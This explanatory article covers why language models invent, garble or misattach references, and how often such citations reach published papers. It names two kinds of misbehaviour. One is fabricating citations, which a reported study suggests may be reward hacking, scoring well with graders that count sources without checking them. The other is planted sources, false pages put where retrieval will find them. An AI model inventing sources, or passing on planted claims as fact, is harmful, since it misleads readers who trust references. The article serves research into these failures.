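# Hallucinated citations and planted sources in large language models: why false evidence is produced, accepted and kept

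## What are hallucinated citations, false sourcing and planted sources?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to look things up and search for literature. Their answers often include references, such as a paper with its authors and journal, a court case or a link to a web page. Readers take a reference to mean that they can check the claim.

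That expectation can fail in several ways. The reference may match no existing work, or it may garble the details of a real one. It may lead to a real work that does not contain the claim, or to a page that does contain it because someone put the falsehood there. "False sourcing" is a loose name for all of these failures. "Hallucination" is often used for many of them too, although they have different causes and need different checks.

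### How a chatbot produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and starts again. If C stands for the text that the model has at the outset and w₁, w₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

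P(w₁, …, wₙ | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. After training, the weights are fixed. They store whatever the model has learned about chemistry, case law or who wrote which paper, but not as a list of records that the program could look up. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) compares the process to smartphone autocomplete. The comparison understates what current models can do, but it is right about how they produce references. A surname, a year or a page range goes into the answer because it is probable after the words before it, and nothing in the formula checks it against the world.

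C is the context, the text the model is given to work from when it answers. It contains the developer's instructions and may also contain text from the user, from retrieval and from memory. The user can type a question, paste an article or upload a file. In retrieval, software around the model searches the web or a database and adds the results to the context. Some products also have a memory feature, which stores notes or past chats and adds them to the context of later sessions. None of this changes the weights. A false claim can therefore enter an answer from the weights, as a result of training, or from the context, through a web page, a user or a stored note.

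A model with web search can still draw on what it memorized in training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search enabled for the reference entries of 931 real papers, giving each paper's title and lead author. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that fame would have made no difference if search had made up for what the models lacked. Part of the gap probably has another cause, since their follow-up check on AI papers suggests that search indexes lag behind the newest publications. Still, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real search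 results available invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they gave.

### Four ways for a reference to fail

A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by a model, that matches no existing work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, gives an example from an experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews. The model cited a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, crediting it to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed lead author does publish on such interventions, and the other two have written papers with her. The volume number fits the year, the page range is plausible, and the DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to a work, begins like the journal's real DOIs.

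A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the author, year, journal or identifier. Ansari, who classified 100 false references from papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, gives the example of a reference to a paper on a reasoning test called MuSR. The reference leaves out two of the paper's authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and names the wrong conference and year.

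An unsupported citation refers to a real source, perhaps with every detail right, but the source does not support the claim it is cited for. A planted source is a false document that someone has put where a model will take it in, either to test the model or to mislead its users.

| Failure | Does the source exist? | Does it contain the claim? | Is its content true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated citation | No | There is no text to check | There is no text to check |
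| Corrupted citation | Yes, under other details | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Unsupported citation | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Planted source, cited accurately | Yes | Yes | No |

With a planted source, the error originates outside the model. Suppose someone posts a page falsely announcing that a town's old bridge closed in March. A resident asks a chatbot about the bridge, the search finds the page, and the answer states the closure as fact with a link. The citation is correct because the page exists, the link works and the page contains the claim, but the claim itself is false.

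That answer would pass a check for hallucinated citations and a check on whether the source supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) sets out rules for human raters who judge whether an answer represents its source accurately. It tells them to disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which it treats as a separate task. The separation is sensible because comparing two texts is much less work than establishing what happened to a bridge. But it means an answer can get a perfect attribution score even if every sentence in it is false.

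### The Cabanac reference, field by field

A single reference can be wrong in more than one way. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac works on detecting fabricated papers, which has little to do with dentistry, and he told Naddaf and Quill that he could not recognise the reference attributed to him.

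The citing paper, *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (2026), by Duane, Ashley and Larkin, tested whether ChatGPT could estimate a dental practice's carbon footprint. The eleventh entry in its reference list resembles *Tortured phrases* (2021), a preprint by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov that was posted online but never formally published. *Tortured phrases* deals with strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Cabanac and his co-authors suspected that translation or rewriting software had produced them.

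| Field | In the dental paper | In reality | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cabanac, Labbé, Magazinov | The same | None |
| Year | 2021 | The same | None |
| Title | "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science" | The same words, then a further subtitle | Incomplete, with nothing made up |
| Journal | *Nature* | None; the work is a preprint | Corrupted |
| DOI | One that did not lead to the preprint | The preprint has its own | Corrupted |
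| Claim it backs | ChatGPT may miss little-cited datasets and whole categories of environmental information | A study of odd wording and other irregularities in journal papers | Unsupported, by all appearances |

Naddaf and Quill report the wrong journal and the wrong DOI. Readers can find the mismatch in the bottom row only by comparing the two papers. Cabanac and colleagues examined wording, suspiciously fast peer review and recycled images, mostly in one engineering journal. They posted their preprint in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so it could not have documented ChatGPT's weaknesses in environmental assessment.

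Cabanac reported the reference in January on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and in March a correction changed it to cite his preprint. The correction fixed the journal and the identifier, but even a flawless reference to the preprint would be an unsupported citation, because the preprint does not support the sentence that cites it.

Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped to identify potentially relevant references and that the team had "independently reviewed and verified" all of them. He called the Cabanac entry "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", which had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the team added the entry after checking the references. The authors knew about the risk, since they warn that ChatGPT can make up references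 just two sentences before they cite Cabanac.

Another entry in their list seems to have the same kind of damage. It credits six researchers with a work called "Pre-train prompting for few-shot learning", and the next entry credits the same six with a survey of prompting methods whose title begins with nearly the same words. The first entry's identifier also appears in Ansari's collection, attached to an invented paper on few-shot learning credited to five other people.

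Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a second false reference to *Nature*. A pharmaceutical journal published a paper that cited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, for a 2019 *Nature* article called "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research". Oransky wrote no such article. Because no real work matches the reference, an editor can only delete it, not correct it like the Cabanac entry.

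Both failures often appear in the same reference list. Retraction Watch's *Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference* describes a 750-word letter with 15 references. Retraction Watch could find only five of the cited papers, and the references for two of those five had wrong details.

### Where the definitions disagree

Researchers do not agree on how much damage makes a reference "hallucinated". *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, represents a citation as a set of five fields:

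M = {title, authors, URL or identifier, venue, year}

Under its definition, a citation is hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all the essential fields. The Cabanac entry counts because no record places that work in *Nature*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, is stricter. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if the reference contains verifiably fabricated details and repeated manual searches have found no corresponding publication. The Cabanac entry would not count, because a search for its title finds the preprint. Published estimates of how many papers contain hallucinated citations therefore depend partly on the definition used.

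Ansari's categories are broad and overlap. He classed 66 of his 100 references as total fabrication and 27 as partial corruption. Four more had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two had unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title for a work that does not exist. One of the partial corruptions names nine power-systems engineers who did publish together in 2020, but its title, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong. It could equally be called a fabrication with real authors' names. A workable test is whether a reader can still identify the real work that the reference distorts. The Cabanac entry passes easily, the Schleider entry fails, and the engineers' entry falls in between because only the author list and year identify the paper.

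It is also hard to prove that a source does not exist. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, said in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that she cannot prove this for an article, but can say where it should be if it were real and that it is not there. This check works well for large indexed journals but badly for small regional ones. The cases that *Nature*'s reporters could not settle included references to regional journals in languages other than English.

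A non-existent reference does not have to originate with the model that prints it. Ansari found one of his 100 already in the reference list of an early version of another paper, and he infers that a model learned it from there in training. The evidence does not establish this, because an author could have copied the entry by hand or a chatbot could have retrieved the paper. In any of these cases, a false reference had already entered the literature that others copy from.

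### Belief, acceptance and memory as behaviour

People often say that a chatbot believes a false claim, accepts a bad source or remembers an earlier conversation. Ansari tells his non-technical readers that a model "doesn't actually know facts", and whether anything inside a model counts as a belief is a philosophical question. These verbs are still useful shorthand for testable behaviour.

Here, a model accepts a planted page if it states the page's claim as fact, with no hedge or warning, when the page is in its context. The control is to remove the page and ask again. Belief is a stronger description, which applies when the model repeats the claim with nothing in the context to suggest it, under different wordings of the question, and in answers to other questions that depend on it. Researchers who train models on false documents test for this. The word "deception" needs the same care.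 When Ansari writes that false references employ "deception strategies", he is describing how they get past a reviewer's habits of checking, and his data contain no evidence of a plan to deceive.

A model remembers something, in the behavioural sense, if its answer depends on material from an earlier exchange. In their dental study, Duane and colleagues asked ChatGPT not to remember previous prompts but found that it "did 'learn'" as they went along, so they ran their three sets of prompts on two different accounts. They do not report whether the prompts shared one conversation, in which case the earlier text was still in the context, or whether a memory feature carried notes from one session to the next. Both would look the same to the user. Repeating the question in a new conversation, once with the memory feature on and once with it off, would distinguish them.

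## Why do language models invent references, and why do real links often fail to support the claim?

References follow a strict pattern of authors, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. Training data contains millions of examples of this pattern, but it may contain the details of any one obscure paper only once, or not at all. A model can therefore always write something that looks like a reference. When its weights hold no information about a work that would fit, it fills the pattern with probable surnames, title words and journals.

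If models recall real references and improvise invented ones, repeating the question should separate the two. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran each prompt three times on ten commercial models. Of the references that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it gave more than once. The match rate also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% for titles given by a single model to 95.6% for titles given by three or more.

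Models' answers about birthdays can be unstable in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn.

The fabrication rate also depends on how familiar the topic is. In an experiment by Linardon and colleagues that Naser summarises, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

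### The argument from facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer the best-known theoretical account of hallucination. They make a separate argument for each of the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict ordinary text and becomes what researchers call a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly.

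For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare producing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. Count the model as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. A model that hardly ever produced falsehoods would have little probability to spare for them, and would do well on this test. But nobody can do well on a test about the birthdays of people who never appear in the training text, because nothing marks out the right date among the 365. Errors in recognition therefore put a floor under errors in production:

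error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. Ordinary pretraining should keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly.

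We can estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen using a method Alan Turing devised, which needs only the sample itself. If a fifth of the birds in a naturalist's log belong to species that occur there only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the log. By the same reasoning, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appears. The number of facts seen once serves only to estimate how many are missing, so the argument holds even if the model remembers every fact it saw once.

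For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays m is 364. With s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, the second term takes off about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. A well-calibrated base model would then get about 18% of birthday questions wrong, or more. As N grows, the third term shrinks towards zero but the second does not, so the floor approaches about 19.5%.

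### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare their models discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank admitting ignorance below giving a passable answer with made-up details.

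Suppose a model has a candidate answer with a 20% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess scores 0.2 on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing wins, as it would at any chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the charge is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The same guess now scores

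0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

and the model does better to abstain. In general a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Grading | Cost of an error | Guess with a 20% chance | Guess with an 80% chance | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
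| t = 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

If a grader rewards answers that look well sourced but does not check the sources, a model scores higher by guessing a reference than by leaving it out, because an invented reference scores as well as a real one.

### How well the theory fits references

The statistical argument explains invented birthdays better than invented references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived an earlier version of the bound and noted that it gives no statistical reason for inventing references, because publications tend to appear more than once in training text. This is plainly true of a famous article, which thousands of reference lists repeat. It is less clear for the obscure papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmark, whose median citation counts ranged from 0 to 7 across fields. Full details of such a paper may appear on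 only a few pages.

Another mismatch is that the theorem deals with questions that have one right answer, whereas someone who asks for eight papers on metal fatigue in bridges lets the model choose which ones to name. The model could limit its list to papers it can cite accurately, so rarity does not explain why it names others.

The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the rest. This fits an identifier such as a DOI or a page range, which is close to arbitrary, better than an author's name or a title, which carry clues about each other and about the subject. As this would predict, titles were consistently the most accurate field in references to real works, and DOIs the least accurate, in earlier studies that Rao and Callison-Burch review. Volume and page numbers were also error-prone.

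According to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same problem, one form of the earlier bound no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate above zero once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. Restoring that minimum requires an extra assumption about how probabilities are spread over those statements. No version of the bound makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their lower bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated.

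The incentive to guess is therefore the likelier explanation for chatbots, but the 2025 paper supports it with a survey of benchmarks and an argument, not an experiment on training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations, though most encourage guessing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi put 900 questions from law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The versions came from successive stages of training, so Naboulsi could compare base models with their own post-trained versions. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited ones, and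 a third had no correct source at all.

Naboulsi found that the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in most base models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger after post-training. Answer length explains only part of this, because asking for citations had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer, by 28.4 points in one version of the analysis and 12.6 in another. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources existed. It gave the post-trained answers higher scores 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

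Naboulsi had registered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that had simply learned to follow instructions could produce the same pattern by supplying citations whenever someone asks, even when it has none. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The measured fabrication rates may also be somewhat too high, because a language model with web search judged whether each source existed, and it failed to confirm real works when its searches worked badly.

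The proposed remedy has had mixed results. Kalai and colleagues revised their paper for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and added a case study of four leading models. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored worse than a program that never answers.

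Moon tried the same instruction on twelve versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The option to abstain changed the models' behavior, while a larger penalty for mistakes had almost no effect. These small models were not trained under such a rule, so the results don't show whether training with penalties would work. In a first attempt, Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, but it did not reliably follow thresholds that had not come up in training.

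### Measured rates of invention

In most laboratory studies, researchers ask models for references and look the results up in bibliographic databases. The largest such study is *GhostCite* (2026), by Xu, Qiu and colleagues. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30, and collected about 332,000. They counted a reference as invalid if no database or web search turned up a closely matching title. Half of the references were invalid, with rates ranging from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The team checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed the verdict for 392.

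Naser tested ten models without search on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557 references. Naser compared each reference with databases and scored the match out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and the rest on authors and year. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. By this measure, GPT-5-mini hallucinated 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated 56.8%.

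Naser also ran a control to see whether models produce references without a request. The instructions told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained any. Naser concludes that the request causes the hallucination. The result shows that the models can follow an instruction not to cite, but it is weak evidence of what they do when nobody mentions citations.

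In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under citation requirements of varying strictness. Stricter requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to claims without support. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Naboulsi's much larger experiment. Demanding more references as a safeguard can therefore replace missing citations, which readers can see, with faulty ones that are harder to notice.

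Search changes the errors that models make in references but does not eliminate them. Rao and Callison-Burch named a work in each prompt, so the models they tested did not have to invent one. Some entries still had a single wrong field, such as a page number. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had supplied the record of a different work.

| Study | Task | Search | What counts as a failure | Result |
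|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List 10, 20 or 30 references in a field | Off and on | No closely matching title | 14.2% to 94.9% across 13 models |
| Naser, strict | List at least eight papers, or choose from a list | Off | Match score below 80 | 11.4% to 56.8% across 10 models |
| Naser, loose | The same | Off | Match score below 65 | 9.3% to 23.8% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Complete the entry for a named paper | On | Any error in the entry | 49.1% of entries |

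### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from how failure is defined. When Naser lowered the passing score from 80 to 65, the worst rate fell from 56.8% to 23.8%. The lower cut-off probably gives a better estimate of how many cited works don't exist, because an automated web check found that 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were genuine. Naser classified only 6% of the supposed hallucinations as having no detectable resemblance to an indexed publication. Most of the failures counted at the cut-off of 80 are therefore corrupted citations or real papers that narrowly missed it.

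The task matters as much. Llama 4 Maverick failed on 45.8% of references in *GhostCite*, but on 33.5% under Naser's strict rule and 11.8% under the loose one. *GhostCite* required a fixed number of references, up to 30 at a time, and a model that knows 12 suitable papers can reach 30 only by inventing the rest or straying from the subject. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use. Naser's prompts created a milder version of this problem by telling models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. The two GPT-5 models gave fewer than half as many references as most of the others and had the lowest strict error rates, which may mean that they gave the instruction about confidence priority over the minimum of eight.

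Failure rates also vary with subject and date. In *GhostCite*, the average rate ranged from 28.8% in language processing to 80.2% in digital libraries. In Naser's audit, it ranged from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, whose journals leave fewer open copies on the web. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The models in Naser's audit also failed more often on recent work (74.1%) than on influential work (55.0%). Both rates exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, presumably because the total also includes prompts that only required the models to choose papers from a supplied list.

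Newer models are not reliably better. Between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini the strict rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4%, but between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 it rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. Naser left out the largest models, so these comparisons cover each developer's cheaper models.

Turning search on had no consistent effect in *GhostCite*. This is surprising, and perhaps models with search did not use it for every item in a long list. The newest commercial models in these studies, tested by Rao and Callison-Burch, were current in spring 2026. The later studies by Naboulsi and Moon use open models of modest size. None of these studies measures the leading models of late 2026, so their rate of invented references remains unknown.

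### Real pages that do not contain the claim

When retrieval works, the model has real links to cite, and the more common failure becomes a citation that does not support the claim. This can happen in several ways.

Search software ranks pages by how well they match the question, and a page can match closely without containing the answer. The resident from the earlier example might now ask when the bridge will reopen. The search returns the council's closure notice, which is about the right bridge but gives no reopening date. The model writes "in September", because repairs of this kind often take six months, and gives a correct link to the notice as its source.

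Naboulsi cites a finding by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that commercial legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, even with access to carefully curated case-law databases. This figure includes answers that cited a real case for a proposition it does not support, so it is not a rate of invented cases.

Merging sources produces a subtler error. For example, a model may read on one page that an inspection found cracks in a bridge and on another that the council closed the bridge, then write that the council closed it because of the cracks. Neither page gives that reason. A reader who follows either link will find half of the sentence confirmed and may well stop there. Condensing a source does similar damage when the model changes "may close" to "will close" or omits that a result came from mice.

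A model can also choose a link after it has written the claim. Chatbots usually put the link at the end of a sentence, so the model chooses the source when the sentence is already part of its input. The retrieved pages are also in the input and may have shaped the sentence. But if the claim came from the model's weights, the model is picking a page to match a sentence it has already written. Some systems do this in a separate step that matches finished sentences to pages. Either way, the link shows only that the page resembles the sentence, and the two may share no more than a subject. The Cabanac reference in the dental paper may have come about this way, since it attaches a preprint about computer-garbled prose to a sentence about ChatGPT's weaknesses.

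### How often links fail to support answers

In the broadest test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists worked in 14 languages and judged accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and were serious in 31% of the answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts.

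Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%, so the average of 31% is a poor estimate for any one of them. The sourcing category also includes answers with missing or misleading attributions, not only unsupported citations. The assistants answered in mid-2025, and their makers have since replaced those products.

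A rating for a whole answer cannot show how many of its sentences have support. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, went through answers from four search chatbots sentence by sentence, using human raters and two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ sentences that need support

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

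An answer can have high precision but low recall. For example, an answer with ten factual sentences and a single, accurate link has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. On average, the chatbots had a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%, so about half the sentences lacked full support and about one citation in four did not support its sentence.

Those chatbots are long out of date, but later work on medical questions found the same problem. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, split answers into single statements and had a language model compare each one with the cited source. Doctors then checked a sample of its verdicts. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If each statement's chance of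 being unsupported were independent of the others, an answer with five statements would have only a 17% chance of being fully supported (0.7⁵). Just over half of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers, as one would expect if a search sometimes returns nothing useful and the model answers anyway.

How good an answer seems is a poor guide to whether its citations support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang also asked their raters how fluent and useful each answer seemed, and the chatbots with higher ratings tended to have worse citations. Part of the reason is that a chatbot that copies closely from the linked pages stays faithful to them but reads stiffly and often fails to address the question. One that writes more freely answers more smoothly and directly, but adds more claims that are not in those pages.

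## How many invented references reach published work, and what happens to them?

The laboratory studies measure what models produce when nobody corrects them. Before an invented reference is published, the authors, reviewers and an editor have all had a chance to delete it. Two large audits from 2026 estimate how many are published anyway. Both date the steep rise to mid-2024, but one puts the total at 146,932 in a single year and the other at 4,046 in a little over three years.

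### An estimate from the rise in missing titles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers come from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work without waiting for peer review. The rest are a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The team tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. A program took the title from each reference, looked for a close match in two bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found one for 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were false alarms, either because they cited non-academic material or because the software had misread the title. A language model removed the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating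 the search cut it to 1.54%, and a final search in Google Scholar found matches for some of the rest.

The remainder is still not a count of hallucinated citations, because authors garbled titles and cited obscure works long before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at how the unmatched share changed over time. It was fairly steady from 2020 to late 2022, and they took that level as the ordinary error rate:

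hallucinated citations ≈ unmatched references − (unmatched share before chatbots × all references)

Suppose one month's papers contain 100,000 references, and 1% of references used to go unmatched. At that rate, 1,000 would go unmatched. If 1,300 do, the estimate is 300 hallucinated citations, but it doesn't identify which of the 1,300 they are.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science, law and the humanities. That totals 12,738 references for the month, and extending the trend to December gives 146,932 for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined one paper in ten. That sample is too small to contain so many, so the PubMed Central figure must have been scaled up to the whole archive.

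The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If their rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points, that would explain more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central. But ordinary errors are unlikely to have started rising in all four archives at once, since the archives cover different fields and the team extracted their references in different ways.

The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It probably leaves out references that give a real title but the wrong journal, as the Cabanac reference does. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title if several papers have cited it, so an invented work can pass as real once enough authors have copied the reference.

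### Checking references one at a time

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the other audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, which links a reference to its record in the PubMed index.

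CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the team identified fabricated references. Software fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. When the two disagreed, filters removed false alarms, such as informally shortened titles. The team then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if the work existed but had a different identifier.

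This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one was 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 level. The "twelvefold" rise in many headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

The system's precision was 91%, so about one flagged reference in eleven was a false alarm. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the method on 500 records but had left out considerable detail about how it worked (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

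### Why the totals differ

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million in four archives | 2.5 million in one archive |
| Period | 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts | Unmatched titles above the old error rate | Individual references found in no database |
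| Total | 146,932, projected for 2025 | 4,046 over the whole period |
| Share of references in PubMed Central, second half of 2025 | 0.27% (August) | About 0.013% (last quarter) |

The last row shows that different archives and periods are not the main reason. Even within PubMed Central, at nearly the same time, the first estimate is about twenty times the second. (The 0.013% is a conversion from 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, with an average of 39 checked references per paper.)

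Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with PubMed identifiers. A work that does not exist has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can carry an identifier only if the number belongs to another paper. The check left out 28.5 million references without identifiers, and invented references are probably more common among those. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report makes the same point, and suspects that publishers' own matching software added the wrong identifiers. The count of 4,046 references is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to the scale, though it doesn't show which individual references are invented.

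### What gets past reviewers

A third study confirmed its cases by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three peer-reviewed conferences on language processing. From about 742,000 references they selected those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, and compared each title with the titles in several databases:

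similarity = 1 − (character changes needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

Any reference whose best match scored below 0.9 was treated as suspect. A 60-character title can therefore differ in six places and still pass, but a title missing its subtitle usually fails. The title in the Cabanac reference is about half as long as the real one, so it would score around 0.5.

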